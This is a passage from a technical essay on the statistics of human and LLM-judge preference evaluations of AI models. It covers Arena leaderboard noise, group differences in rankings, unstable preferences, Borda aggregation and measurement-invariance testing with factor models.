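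With the Bradley–Terry model, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the global ranking was 0.04. The users cast too few votes to support Gârbacea and colleagues' conclusion that the global ranking does not predict most users' preferences. They entered 59 queries each on average, and some entered only 25. At one vote per query, a typical user saw each of the 20 models about six times and never saw most of the 190 possible pairs.

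Suppose that all 115 users had exactly the same preferences. Their personal rankings would still differ from the global one by chance, and the expected correlation would be about

*s* / √(*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the models' true strengths and *e* is the standard error of a strength estimated from one user's votes. If a model appears in *k* fairly even comparisons, *e* is about 2/√*k* logits. The table assumes that *s* is 0.6 logits, or about 100 points on the chess scale.

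| Votes by one user | Appearances per model | Standard error (logits) | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

A few very active users raise the average number of votes, so most people cast fewer than 59. Ties also carry less information than decisive votes. A reasonable estimate is therefore that noise alone would produce an average correlation between 0.4 and 0.55. Noise could lower it to 0.04 only if the models' strengths had a standard deviation of about six points, which is impossible for a set of models ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Dolly.

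The 0.04 correlation is more likely an artefact of fitting the Bradley–Terry model to so little data than a result of real disagreement between users. For example, Bradley–Terry has no finite estimate for an AI model that won all of its two or three comparisons. Gârbacea and colleagues also used the same votes to calculate Elo ratings, the chess system that updates a score after every game, and these had an average correlation of 0.43 with the global ranking. If the users' preferences had nothing to do with the global order, both methods should have shown it. The paper suggests that Elo smooths personal rankings toward the aggregate, but each user's ratings start out equal and use only that user's votes, so nothing pulls them toward the global order. The Elo result is about what 115 people with identical preferences would produce, although it could also hide real differences between the users.

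Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' rankings from their topics and writing style. For Elo, the error was 35% smaller than when they predicted the average ranking for everybody. This suggests that users differ systematically. However, the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the prediction model's design to minimize the error on those same 18.

Asking people the same question twice is a more direct way to measure noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If a person picks their usual favorite with probability *p* each time, the two choices match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. By this rough estimate, one vote in five goes against the voter's usual preference.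 The sample is small, but a personal ranking built from six appearances per model is unreliable with that much noise.

If each user votes only once, adding more users doesn't show which model has the higher average value to users. Suppose 70% of users prefer A by 1 logit and 30% prefer B by 3. A wins about 53% of the votes, but B has the larger average advantage, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. A population whose users all mildly preferred A could produce the same 53%. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times a user must repeat a comparison on the same task before an analyst can rank models by average value. They prove that this number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between two models. Arena's early votes still fell well short of this requirement.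 Aiyer and Shao note that 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

### How few votes decide the top rank

A few votes can also decide the top ranks in a large dataset. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes that most influenced the order of the leading models. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing only two changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the second-place version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

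Removing two random votes would almost never have this effect. The result shows how close the two versions were, and close contests also occur without human judges. In a similar ranking of NBA teams, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. MT-bench, which uses 80 fixed questions and expert evaluators, was more robust. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the top model.

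A near-tie like this can easily look like a difference between groups. Suppose the 57,477 votes were split in half by whether the voter was born on an even or an odd date. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 is almost zero across all the votes, so a version that leads in one half must trail by about the same amount in the other. The two halves would nearly always produce opposite rankings, even though birth dates don't affect which version people prefer.

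The gap between two models' scores is more informative than their ranks. In a group the size of a HUMAINE stratum, a model appears in about 160 comparisons. If an analyst fitted two such groups separately, the change in the gap from one group to the other would have a standard error of about 55 points. A change of 50 points could therefore easily arise by chance, and it could move a model many places on a leaderboard where scores are close together. HUMAINE's statistical model reduces this error by sharing information between groups.

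### Who votes, what they ask and how they judge

Magistral Medium was among the five best models in HUMAINE, but the same June 2025 version ranks last of 52 in the global ranking in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. This shift is much larger than the one between age groups. HUMAINE paid its participants and required at least three turns, whereas Arena's voters are volunteers who can vote after one turn. The two sites may also have run the model with different settings, in which case people were judging different kinds of response.

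Even when the responses come from the same models under the same settings, two groups can produce different rankings because they differ in who votes, what they ask, or how they judge the responses. On Arena, for example, Polish voters might include more programmers than English voters, or they might ask for more help with translation. A Polish and an English speaker with similar jobs might also read the same two responses and prefer different ones. Only this last case is a difference in preference between otherwise similar people.

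HUMAINE records each participant's age, ethnicity, politics and country, and weights the results to match the census. This corrects the mix of these traits, but pensioners who join Prolific may still be unusually comfortable with computers. GPT-4.1 labeled each conversation by topic, so an analyst could compare age groups on health questions alone. This would remove some of the difference in what people ask, though questions about knee pain and contraception would still count as the same topic. Each conversation is unique, and Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't show the same responses to another age group.

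The 2025 Arena votes reveal much less about the voters because they include no voter IDs. LMArena (2025), as Arena then called itself, gives an ID only to each evaluation session, which links the votes within one conversation. The prompts are public, so researchers can compare languages on similar tasks. But according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, so the data can't show how two groups judge the same responses. The 2023 votes include a voter ID, which helps separate one busy voter from many occasional ones, but they can't show how two groups judge the same responses either.

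Researchers can separate differences in preference from differences in what people ask by giving everyone the same prompts and responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants started with prompts the researchers had written, then wrote their own. If people in two countries disagree only on the prompts they wrote themselves, the likely cause is that they asked different things, but that can't explain a disagreement about identical responses to the researchers' prompts.

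| Dataset | Who votes | What they ask | How they judge the same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | Age, ethnicity, politics and country known | Own topics, with labels | Can't be separated |
| Arena, 2025 | Only the prompt language known | Own prompts, published | Can't be separated |
| Arena, 2023 | Anonymous voter ID | Own prompts, published | Can't be separated |
| Community Alignment | Country known | Shared prompts, then own | Separable where people saw the same responses |

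People who judge the same material may still disagree for no lasting reason. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), several readers compared the same pairs of stories. They chose GPT-5's stories over GPT-4o's for empathy about 69% of the time, but agreement between readers was weak for every pair of models. Since the stories were the same, the disagreement must come from how the readers judged them. Each reader would have to judge some pairs twice to show how much of the disagreement reflects stable taste and how much reflects inconsistency, like that of the ten people who contradicted themselves after three days.

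## What a changed ranking can mean

Suppose novice and expert programmers judge the same responses from two AI models, and each group ranks a different model first. The difference has at least four possible explanations.

A ranking may change between two groups of users because the responses serve them differently. Advice on coffee, for example, can suit a healthy user but harm one with hypertension. Or the groups may value the same qualities differently. Both may notice that one response is thorough and the other quick to read, but one group, such as experts, may care more about thoroughness. The groups may also understand the question differently. When asked which response is more "helpful", some people will look for the most information and others for the fastest way to act. Finally, the votes may reflect little stable preference, because people who have to choose will choose even when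 they have no opinion.

A changed ranking means that the construct, or what the votes measure, has changed only if the two groups understand the question differently. Comparing their rankings is then like comparing a list of the tallest people with a list of the heaviest. If the groups differ in needs or values instead, their votes measure the same thing but produce different results, which psychometricians call impact. Needs and values overlap, since a novice may prefer short responses because long ones are hard to follow. Measuring outcomes can help separate the two, for example by testing whether novices fix their program faster after reading the short response.

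### One flip from two causes

In a hypothetical example, model X scores 8 out of 10 for depth and 3 for brevity, while model Y scores 4 for depth and 8 for brevity. Novices and experts agree on these scores but weight the two qualities differently.

| Evaluators | Weight on depth | Weight on brevity | Total for X | Total for Y | Votes for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 9% |
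| Experts | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 90% |

The last column uses the gap between the totals as a gap in logits, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If *w* is the weight on depth, X leads by 4*w* − 5(1 − *w*) = 9*w* − 5, so the ranking flips at *w* = 5/9, or about 0.56.

Now suppose that novices and experts want exactly the same things from a chatbot, but "helpful" can be read in two ways. Some evaluators take it to mean "thorough" and look only at depth, where X leads by 4, so they choose X 98% of the time. Others take it to mean "quick to use" and look only at brevity, where Y leads by 5, so they choose X less than 1% of the time. If 9% of the novices and 92% of the experts read the word as "thorough", X again gets 9% of the novices' votes and 90% of the experts'.

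For this pair, we have only each group's share of votes for X, and both explanations fit those shares. More votes would make the shares more precise without favoring either explanation. Votes on other pairs may not help either. If every novice took "helpful" to mean a blend of 30% depth and 70% brevity, and every expert took it to mean 80% depth and 20% brevity, the votes would match the table's explanation for every possible pair of models. To find the cause, an analyst needs answers to other questions, such as which response is deeper or what the evaluator took "helpful" to mean.

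In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to the human votes that developers use in training. They point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A developer might personalize the model if people's values differ, but should fix the question if people read it differently, because measurement invariance then fails.

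Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistency checks can't detect this failure, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer next week. In the example, a consistency check would favor the evaluators with the narrower reading, because those who look only at depth would repeat their choice 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the experts who weigh both qualities.

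### Agreement on qualities, disagreement on winners

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a real case similar to the depth and brevity example. They had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. They excluded two judges that strongly favored one position on the page. When two of the other 19 chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, the judges split 8 to 11 on the winner, yet all 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers found the other more insightful. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 cases, agreeing 57.6% of the time on the winner and 92.8% on the attributes.

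The figure for LLM judges somewhat overstates their agreement, because it covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer after the responses were swapped. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy, compared with 50% for random answers.

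Cao and colleagues also estimated how much weight each judge gives each attribute. These weights were stable within a judge but differed between judges, even when the researchers fitted them to the same attribute judgments. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Differences in how judges perceive the attributes therefore can't explain all of the disagreement. But a judge that took "better" to mean "kinder" would get the same weights as one that valued kindness more, so the weights don't show whether judges differ in their values or in how they understand "better".

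Human annotators often disagree about length. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found clear disagreement on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, each with several people judging every pair. They attributed 38% and 44% of these disagreements at least partly to length, and 20% and 22% to an ambiguous prompt. When one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response described the software in the first person, while the other imitated its command line. Evaluators who choose differently here may disagree only about what the user wanted.

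Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than errors. This is plausible for disagreements about length and format, but they inferred the causes from reading the prompts and responses, not from repeated votes.

People's stated priorities only partly predict how they score responses. In the PRISM dataset, collected in late 2023, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then scored responses from 21 models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that participants who prioritized a quality favored models that other people perceived as strong on it, but didn't favor responses that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it. Their priorities also didn't predict how much length affected their scores, whereas a written request for shorter answers did.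 Two people who both put factuality first may therefore reward different features of a text.

### Which flips count as faults

Whether a changed ranking is a measurement fault depends on the construct, meaning what the evaluation is supposed to measure. That could be a response's quality for an average user, its fitness for this user's purpose, or how much the evaluator likes the response. The table assumes that the prompts and responses stay the same.

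| Construct | Ranking changes with the user described | Ranking changes with the evaluator group |
|---|---|---|
| Quality for an average user | Fault | Fault |
| Fitness for this user's purpose | Can be real | Fault |
| The evaluator's own liking | Fault | Can be real |

Quality for an average user depends on a fixed population. If half the users in the example are novices and half are experts, Y leads by an average of 0.05 points, which is practically a tie. Novice and expert evaluators should both reach this result. If each group instead rates its own favorite far ahead, its members have judged quality for themselves rather than for the average user, and the flip in ranking is an error. If 60% of users were experts, X would lead by 0.4 points, but that ranking would apply to a different population.

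Fitness for this user's purpose should change with the user but not with the evaluator. The weight-loss advice, for example, suited most people but not a girl recovering from anorexia. If novice and expert evaluators read the same description of a novice and still rank the models differently, at least one group is misjudging what that novice needs.

What an evaluator likes can differ between groups without anything being wrong, but a paragraph about somebody else shouldn't change it. If it does, the evaluator has probably started judging on behalf of the person described.

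Even when a ranking could really differ between user contexts, an observed change may have another cause, such as unstable votes or different readings of the question. On Arena, how well a response suits the user and how much the evaluator likes it are nearly the same, because visitors judge responses to their own prompts. Evaluators who judge responses to other people's prompts need clear instructions on which of the two to judge.

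### Votes without a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some votes don't express a preference, and they sort votes into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so rewording the question may change it. A measurement artifact results from a failure of the procedure, such as an annotator misunderstanding the task. A genuine preference reflects the person's real values or tastes and usually stays the same over time and under different wording.

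One PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another was asked to score the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice and gave it 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. PRISM participants scored up to four responses to a prompt together, so a score may also have depended on the other responses.

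To estimate how common such inconsistencies are, Ghafouri and colleagues counted how often the same person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found this in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM. They also found it in 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts.

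Both figures include differences that may be justified. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two responses weren't identical. The PluriHarms ratings cover seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points. But in one of those pairs, two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor had average ratings of 80 and 65, so many people may have seen a real difference.

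An appendix reports a much higher rate for PRISM, about 55% of 44,000 pairs. This larger set probably consists mostly of different models' responses to the same prompt, since pairing such responses within PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations would give about 44,000 pairs. The participants' task was to score different responses differently, so the 55% is weak evidence about stability.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five annotators, with 50 points as the threshold for "harmful". In their appendix, the verdict flips for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the panels come only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for another 11 when they come only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure seems to combine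 the two tests. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, where a small shift can flip a majority of five.

A deeper problem is how the test defines inconsistency. For each person, it divides the variance of their ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected in a random set of their ratings. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 therefore counts as consistent, while someone who distinguishes mild questions from dangerous ones can count as inconsistent. The half of raters counted as more consistent gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. This may mean that they judged by theme, not that their preferences were more genuine.

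Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on content and wording. Critics might object that a statistical model with separate noise terms for each annotator could absorb the inconsistencies. But a person with no opinion and a person who reads the question differently require different remedies, whatever the true rates are. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction and so won't average out over many votes, but this argument relies on the questionable measure.

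They also respond to the objection that such checks cost too much, noting that repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. They concede that it is still unknown how common these problems are in other datasets and how much they affect trained models.

Pairwise choices can be unstable too, particularly when each option has different advantages. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Some changes may have come from reflection, which an evaluation shouldn't dismiss as noise. In the three-day repeat test of AI responses in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people stuck with 74% of their choices when they had called one response "much better"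 and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The test was small, so this difference could be due to chance.

People may not notice when someone reverses their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and justified their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly swapped in the response they had rejected, and they missed the swap 91% of the time. But the page didn't show the two responses side by side, and some people's justifications still matched their original choice. Even if their original preference was real, people could have missed the swap because they didn't remember an unfamiliar text well.

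Purely random votes can't explain the 9% and 90% in the depth and brevity example, because they would pull both groups toward 50%. Constructed preferences can explain them if the wording of the question or the description of the user pushes most of a group in the same direction.

### What one score does with mixed votes

A leaderboard that combines novices' and experts' votes still produces a single ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects votes but is missing from the data, including who the evaluator is and how they read the instructions. It proves that fitting a single set of Bradley–Terry scores to votes affected by hidden context ranks the options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes spread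 evenly over all pairs.

The result follows because, at the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A model's predicted wins rise with its score, so if every pair gets equal weight, the model with more wins must have the higher score. Arena doesn't sample all pairs equally, but *Pluralistic Leaderboards* describes how Arena's published method gives more weight to votes on rarely sampled pairs, which corrects for the uneven sampling.

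Under a Borda count, the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose 55% of users rank three models in the order X, Y, Z and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. With only X and Y, X comes first with 55% of the votes. When Z is added, 55% of users still prefer X to each rival, so X averages 55%. Y averages 72.5%, because 45% prefer it to X and 100% prefer it to Z. Y is now first, although nobody changed their mind about X and Y. An analyst should check that two groups' rankings cover the same models before interpreting a difference between them.

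A Borda count also ignores how much each user cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, 80% of them from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so their votes train the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such votes alone. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

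Their proof assumes that each vote shows only which option is better for that evaluator. If people choose more reliably when the difference in benefit between the options is larger, votes also give some information about the size of that difference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that people choose this way and obtains much less pessimistic bounds on the loss of average benefit.

Identical votes can also come from very different populations. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* constructs two populations that give the same results for every pair of six models, a to f. In one, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, tastes are more varied, but everyone's favorite is a, b or c. The Bradley–Terry ranking runs from a to f in both cases. Its top three models include every user's favorite in the varied population, but they are the three that 40% of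 users in the divided population like least.

Votes can also depart from the Bradley–Terry model for more than one reason. In Arena's data, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that votes between related models are generally more lopsided than their scores predict. This could be because voters differ or because similar responses are easier to compare, and the Arena data can't distinguish between these explanations.

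Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case in which they knew the hidden context. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one part of a dataset and the more harmless response in the other. The researchers fitted a range of possible scores for each response, instead of a single score, and calculated how much of the variation the responses explained. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness votes and 0.77 for the harmlessness votes, but only 0.53 for the combined data. The drop correctly indicated that the votes mixed two standards. However, people who shared one standard but had different needs could produce a similar drop, so the method can detect hidden context but not identify its cause.

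## Testing invariance when evaluators answer several questions

Votes on a single question can't show whether novices and experts want different things from a response or understand the question differently. Ratings on several narrower questions let an analyst check whether the answers are related in the same way in both groups. Some preference evaluations, such as HUMAINE with its five questions, already collect several answers.

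Suppose evaluators rate how accurate, relevant, clear, complete and safe chatbot responses are, using a 1 to 7 scale for each question. Half the evaluators see only the query (context-blind), and the other half also read a description of the user (context-aware). Before comparing the two sets of ratings, an analyst needs to know whether the five questions work the same way in both conditions.

### The formal definition

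The standard definition of measurement invariance comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, which credits it to Mellenbergh:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here *x* is the set of ratings, *w* is the latent variable (the true quality of the response) and *v* is the evaluator's group or condition. F is the distribution of the ratings, which gives the probability of each possible set. The equation means that once we know a response's true quality, the evaluator's group or condition doesn't help us predict its ratings.

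Average scores can differ between groups without violating invariance. For example, the context-aware evaluators' average rating would be higher if they received better responses. A finding of invariance also applies only to the groups tested. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not between age groups within each sex. Similarly, invariance between the two context conditions wouldn't show that younger and older evaluators are comparable.

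### A model for five ratings

Nobody observes *w*, so analysts need a model that connects it to the ratings. The usual choice is a factor model, which has the same form for each question:

rating = ν + λη + ε

The latent quality η (eta) is what Meredith's general definition calls *w*. Its scale is arbitrary, so we can set 0 to an average response and 1 to a response one standard deviation better. The intercept ν (nu) is the expected rating of an average response. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the expected rating rises when quality rises by 1. The error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the rating. If "clear" has an intercept of 5 and a loading of 0.9, the expected clarity rating is 5 for an average response and 5.9 for a response one standard deviation better.

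We can estimate the loadings without observing quality, because they determine how strongly the ratings vary together. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance between two questions is the product of their loadings. Suppose "relevant" has a covariance of 0.36 with both "clear" and "complete", and those two have a covariance of 0.81 with each other. The squared loading of "relevant" is then 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.81 = 0.16, so its loading is 0.4. The same calculation gives a loading of 0.9 for each of the other two.

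These covariances have to be calculated across responses, not across AI models. HUMAINE compared 28 models, and a correlation of 0.5 calculated from 28 cases has a standard error of about 0.14. With 2,000 responses, the standard error would be about 0.02. Correlations between model averages also mean something different. A careful developer may produce models that are both clear and safe, so the two averages would rise together even if clarity and safety were unrelated among the responses of any one model. It also isn't obvious what population the models represent. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them based on very few pre-trained models.

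Using responses as the unit creates a different problem, because responses aren't independent of each other. Several come from the same model, and each evaluator rates many of them. If the same response appears in both conditions, the two groups of ratings are also linked. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe a similar case, in which a researcher splits students by gender although boys and girls share classrooms. A simple model that treats the groups as separate would be wrong, so they recommend multilevel models that represent the classrooms. Randomly assigning each response to only one condition could avoid part of the problem.

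### Four levels of invariance

Analysts test invariance in steps, and each step requires more parts of the statistical model to be the same in every group. The table is based on work by Leitgöb and colleagues.

| Level | What is the same in every group | What can be compared |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which latent variable | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Unstandardized associations with latent quality |
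| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also average latent quality |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same as scalar |

Configural invariance would fail if context-blind evaluators answered all five questions from one general impression, while context-aware evaluators judged whether a response was well written separately from whether it was right for the user. Modeling the second group's ratings would then require two latent variables instead of one, so the groups would have no shared quantity to compare.

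Metric invariance, which requires equal loadings across conditions, is the most useful level for a leaderboard. One AI model's lead over another is an association between latent quality and which model wrote the response, so equal loadings let the analyst test whether that lead is larger in the context-aware condition. This comparison works only if no question favors one model's responses for reasons other than quality, which the analyst has to check separately.

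A statement such as "responses are worse than they seem to evaluators who don't know the user" compares average quality between conditions, so it requires scalar invariance. Meredith's data show how this can fail. When 86 women and 71 men took twelve cognitive tests, a model that explained every sex difference through the shared abilities fitted poorly. Some tests, including one of general information, had sex differences that the shared abilities didn't explain. Meredith attributed the difference in general information to the men's higher level of education.

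According to Leitgöb and colleagues, most applied studies don't test strict invariance, because comparing latent averages doesn't require it. Meredith argues that fairness does require it when someone uses the scores for selection. Suppose a company accepts responses with an average rating of at least 5, and a response deserves 4.5. If the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.3 points in one condition and 0.6 in the other, the response passes about 5% of the time in the first and about 20% in the second.

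Strict invariance also matters more when ratings are ordered categories, such as a scale from 1 to 7. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that comparing the plain averages of such ratings requires strict invariance of every question. With yes-or-no questions, scalar invariance isn't enough to compare latent averages either, so an evaluation that replaces its seven-point ratings with simple choices loses detail and also makes latent averages harder to compare.

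### Two ways for the questions to fail

Suppose that reading about the user makes evaluators more cautious, so that the intercept for "safe" falls from 5 to 4 and nothing else changes. Context-blind evaluators give a response of average quality a 5 on all five questions. Context-aware evaluators give it a 4 on "safe" and a 5 on the other four, so its mean score falls from 5.0 to 4.8 although its quality is the same.

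If both groups rate every AI model, each model loses the same 0.2 points and the ranking doesn't change. But if one model gets only context-blind ratings and another only context-aware ratings, the second has a 0.2-point disadvantage, which could easily change the ranking. When the three models that Kempermann and colleagues tested gave health advice without a profile, their scores were only 0.1 points apart, also on a seven-point scale.

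A change in a loading instead distorts differences between models. Context-blind evaluators can't easily tell what is relevant to an unknown user, so their ratings of "relevant" might have a loading of 0.4 rather than 0.9. If model X's responses are truly one standard deviation better than model Y's, X leads by 0.9 points on this question among context-aware evaluators and by 0.4 among context-blind ones. On the average of all five questions, its lead shrinks from 0.9 to 0.8.

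The factor model can detect both failures because the other four questions stay the same, whereas a real drop in quality would lower all five ratings. However, the model can't detect a fault that affects every question alike. If context-aware evaluators were simply stricter and took one point off every rating, the estimated quality would fall. If every loading fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the estimated differences in quality between responses would shrink, and X's estimated lead would fall by more than half. Passing every invariance test therefore doesn't rule out a general change in how evaluators rate.

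Neither failure can reverse the order of two AI models within one condition if the loadings are positive and the intercepts are the same for both models, because the better model still has the higher expected rating on every question. In Itzhak and colleagues' study, switching between the beginner and advanced-developer personas reversed the order of two models whose responses stayed the same. Changes in the intercepts or loadings on one shared quality could not produce this reversal, so the two personas must lead judges to value different qualities.

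### Comparing the nested models

The analyst tests each level by fitting the factor model with and without the extra equalities and checking how much worse the restricted version fits. Five questions in two conditions provide 40 numbers to explain (5 averages, 5 variances and 10 covariances in each condition). The configural model uses 30 parameters, the metric model 26, the scalar model 22 and the strict model 17. Equal loadings save four parameters instead of five because the spread of quality in the second condition is now free to differ. The scalar model also saves only four more because it has to estimate a difference in average quality. General changes go undetected because these parameters are free.

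The chi-square statistic measures the distance between a model's predictions and the data. If the equalities are true, using four fewer parameters should raise it by more than 9.5 only 5% of the time. But a large sample makes even trivial differences significant. A small mismatch in loadings that adds about 3 points to chi-square with 500 responses adds about 30 with 5,000.

Analysts therefore also look at fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and falls toward 0 as the model's fit approaches that of a model that treats the questions as unrelated. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0 for a perfect fit and measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom, which is the number of values to explain minus the number of parameters. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the widely used cutoffs from Chen (2007): the added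 equalities are acceptable if CFI changes by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA by no more than 0.015.

These criteria can lead to different conclusions. *A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students' perception, motivation, and performance* tested whether questionnaires about computational thinking were invariant between male and female students.

| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
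|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 267.65 | 160 | 0.977 | 0.049 |
| Metric | 281.60 | 170 | 0.976 | 0.048 |
| Scalar | 351.75 | 185 | 0.966 | 0.056 |

Constraining the loadings to be equal raised chi-square by 13.95 for 10 degrees of freedom, which could easily be chance (p = 0.175). Constraining the intercepts as well raised it by another 70.15 for 15 degrees of freedom, far more than chance would explain. But CFI fell by exactly 0.010 and RMSEA rose by 0.008, so the study accepted scalar invariance. A slightly stricter CFI cutoff would have reversed that decision. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* acknowledges that there is no consensus on which indices or cutoffs to use.

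### When only some questions fail

Full invariance rarely holds in survey data. If only a few questions fail, an analyst can use partial invariance, which lets their intercepts or loadings differ between groups and keeps the rest equal. In the example, "safe" would get its own intercept in each condition, and the other four questions would correctly show no difference in quality. The usual minimum is two questions with equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues report that some studies found this insufficient, while a later simulation found that partial invariance works under a range of conditions. The correction applies only to the estimated latent quality, so the plain average of the five ratings is still 0.2 points too low.

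Partial invariance also requires deciding which questions have changed. The ratings in the example fit another explanation equally well, in which quality fell by 1.11 and context-aware evaluators became one point more lenient on the other four questions. The fall in quality would lower every rating by 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 point, and the leniency would cancel that drop on those four. Choosing between the explanations therefore depends on which is more plausible, and most people would find one changed question more plausible than four.

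The search becomes impractical by hand when there are many groups. With HUMAINE's 22 demographic groups and five rated questions, researchers would have to check 220 loadings and intercepts. They often use the alignment method instead, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014. It starts from the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts. It then sets each group's average quality and spread so that as many loadings and intercepts as possible match across groups, accepting a few large differences rather than many moderate ones. The aligned model fits the data as well as the configural model.

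As a rule of thumb, alignment works if fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. Leitgöb and colleagues consider the exact percentage less important than whether the simplest explanation of the data is the true one, because alignment always picks the simplest. It has recovered the right answer even when half of the parameters differed. But if context had changed four questions out of five, alignment would wrongly identify the fifth as the one that changed.

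When there are many small differences between groups rather than a few large ones, a Bayesian version of the factor model can let every loading and intercept vary slightly. For instance, the analyst may assume that these differences have a variance of 0.01, so that most are smaller than 0.2. This works well if the differences cancel out, but a large difference gets pulled toward the average of the groups, which biases the results.

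### Whether fair comparison requires invariance

Leitgöb and colleagues write that invariance "simply guarantees" that measures can be compared, and many methodologists consider scalar invariance necessary for comparing averages. In *Non-Invariance?* (2021), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue that this requirement is overstated. They attribute much of the failure of invariance in international surveys to the arithmetic of closed-ended scales rather than to people in different cultures understanding the questions differently.

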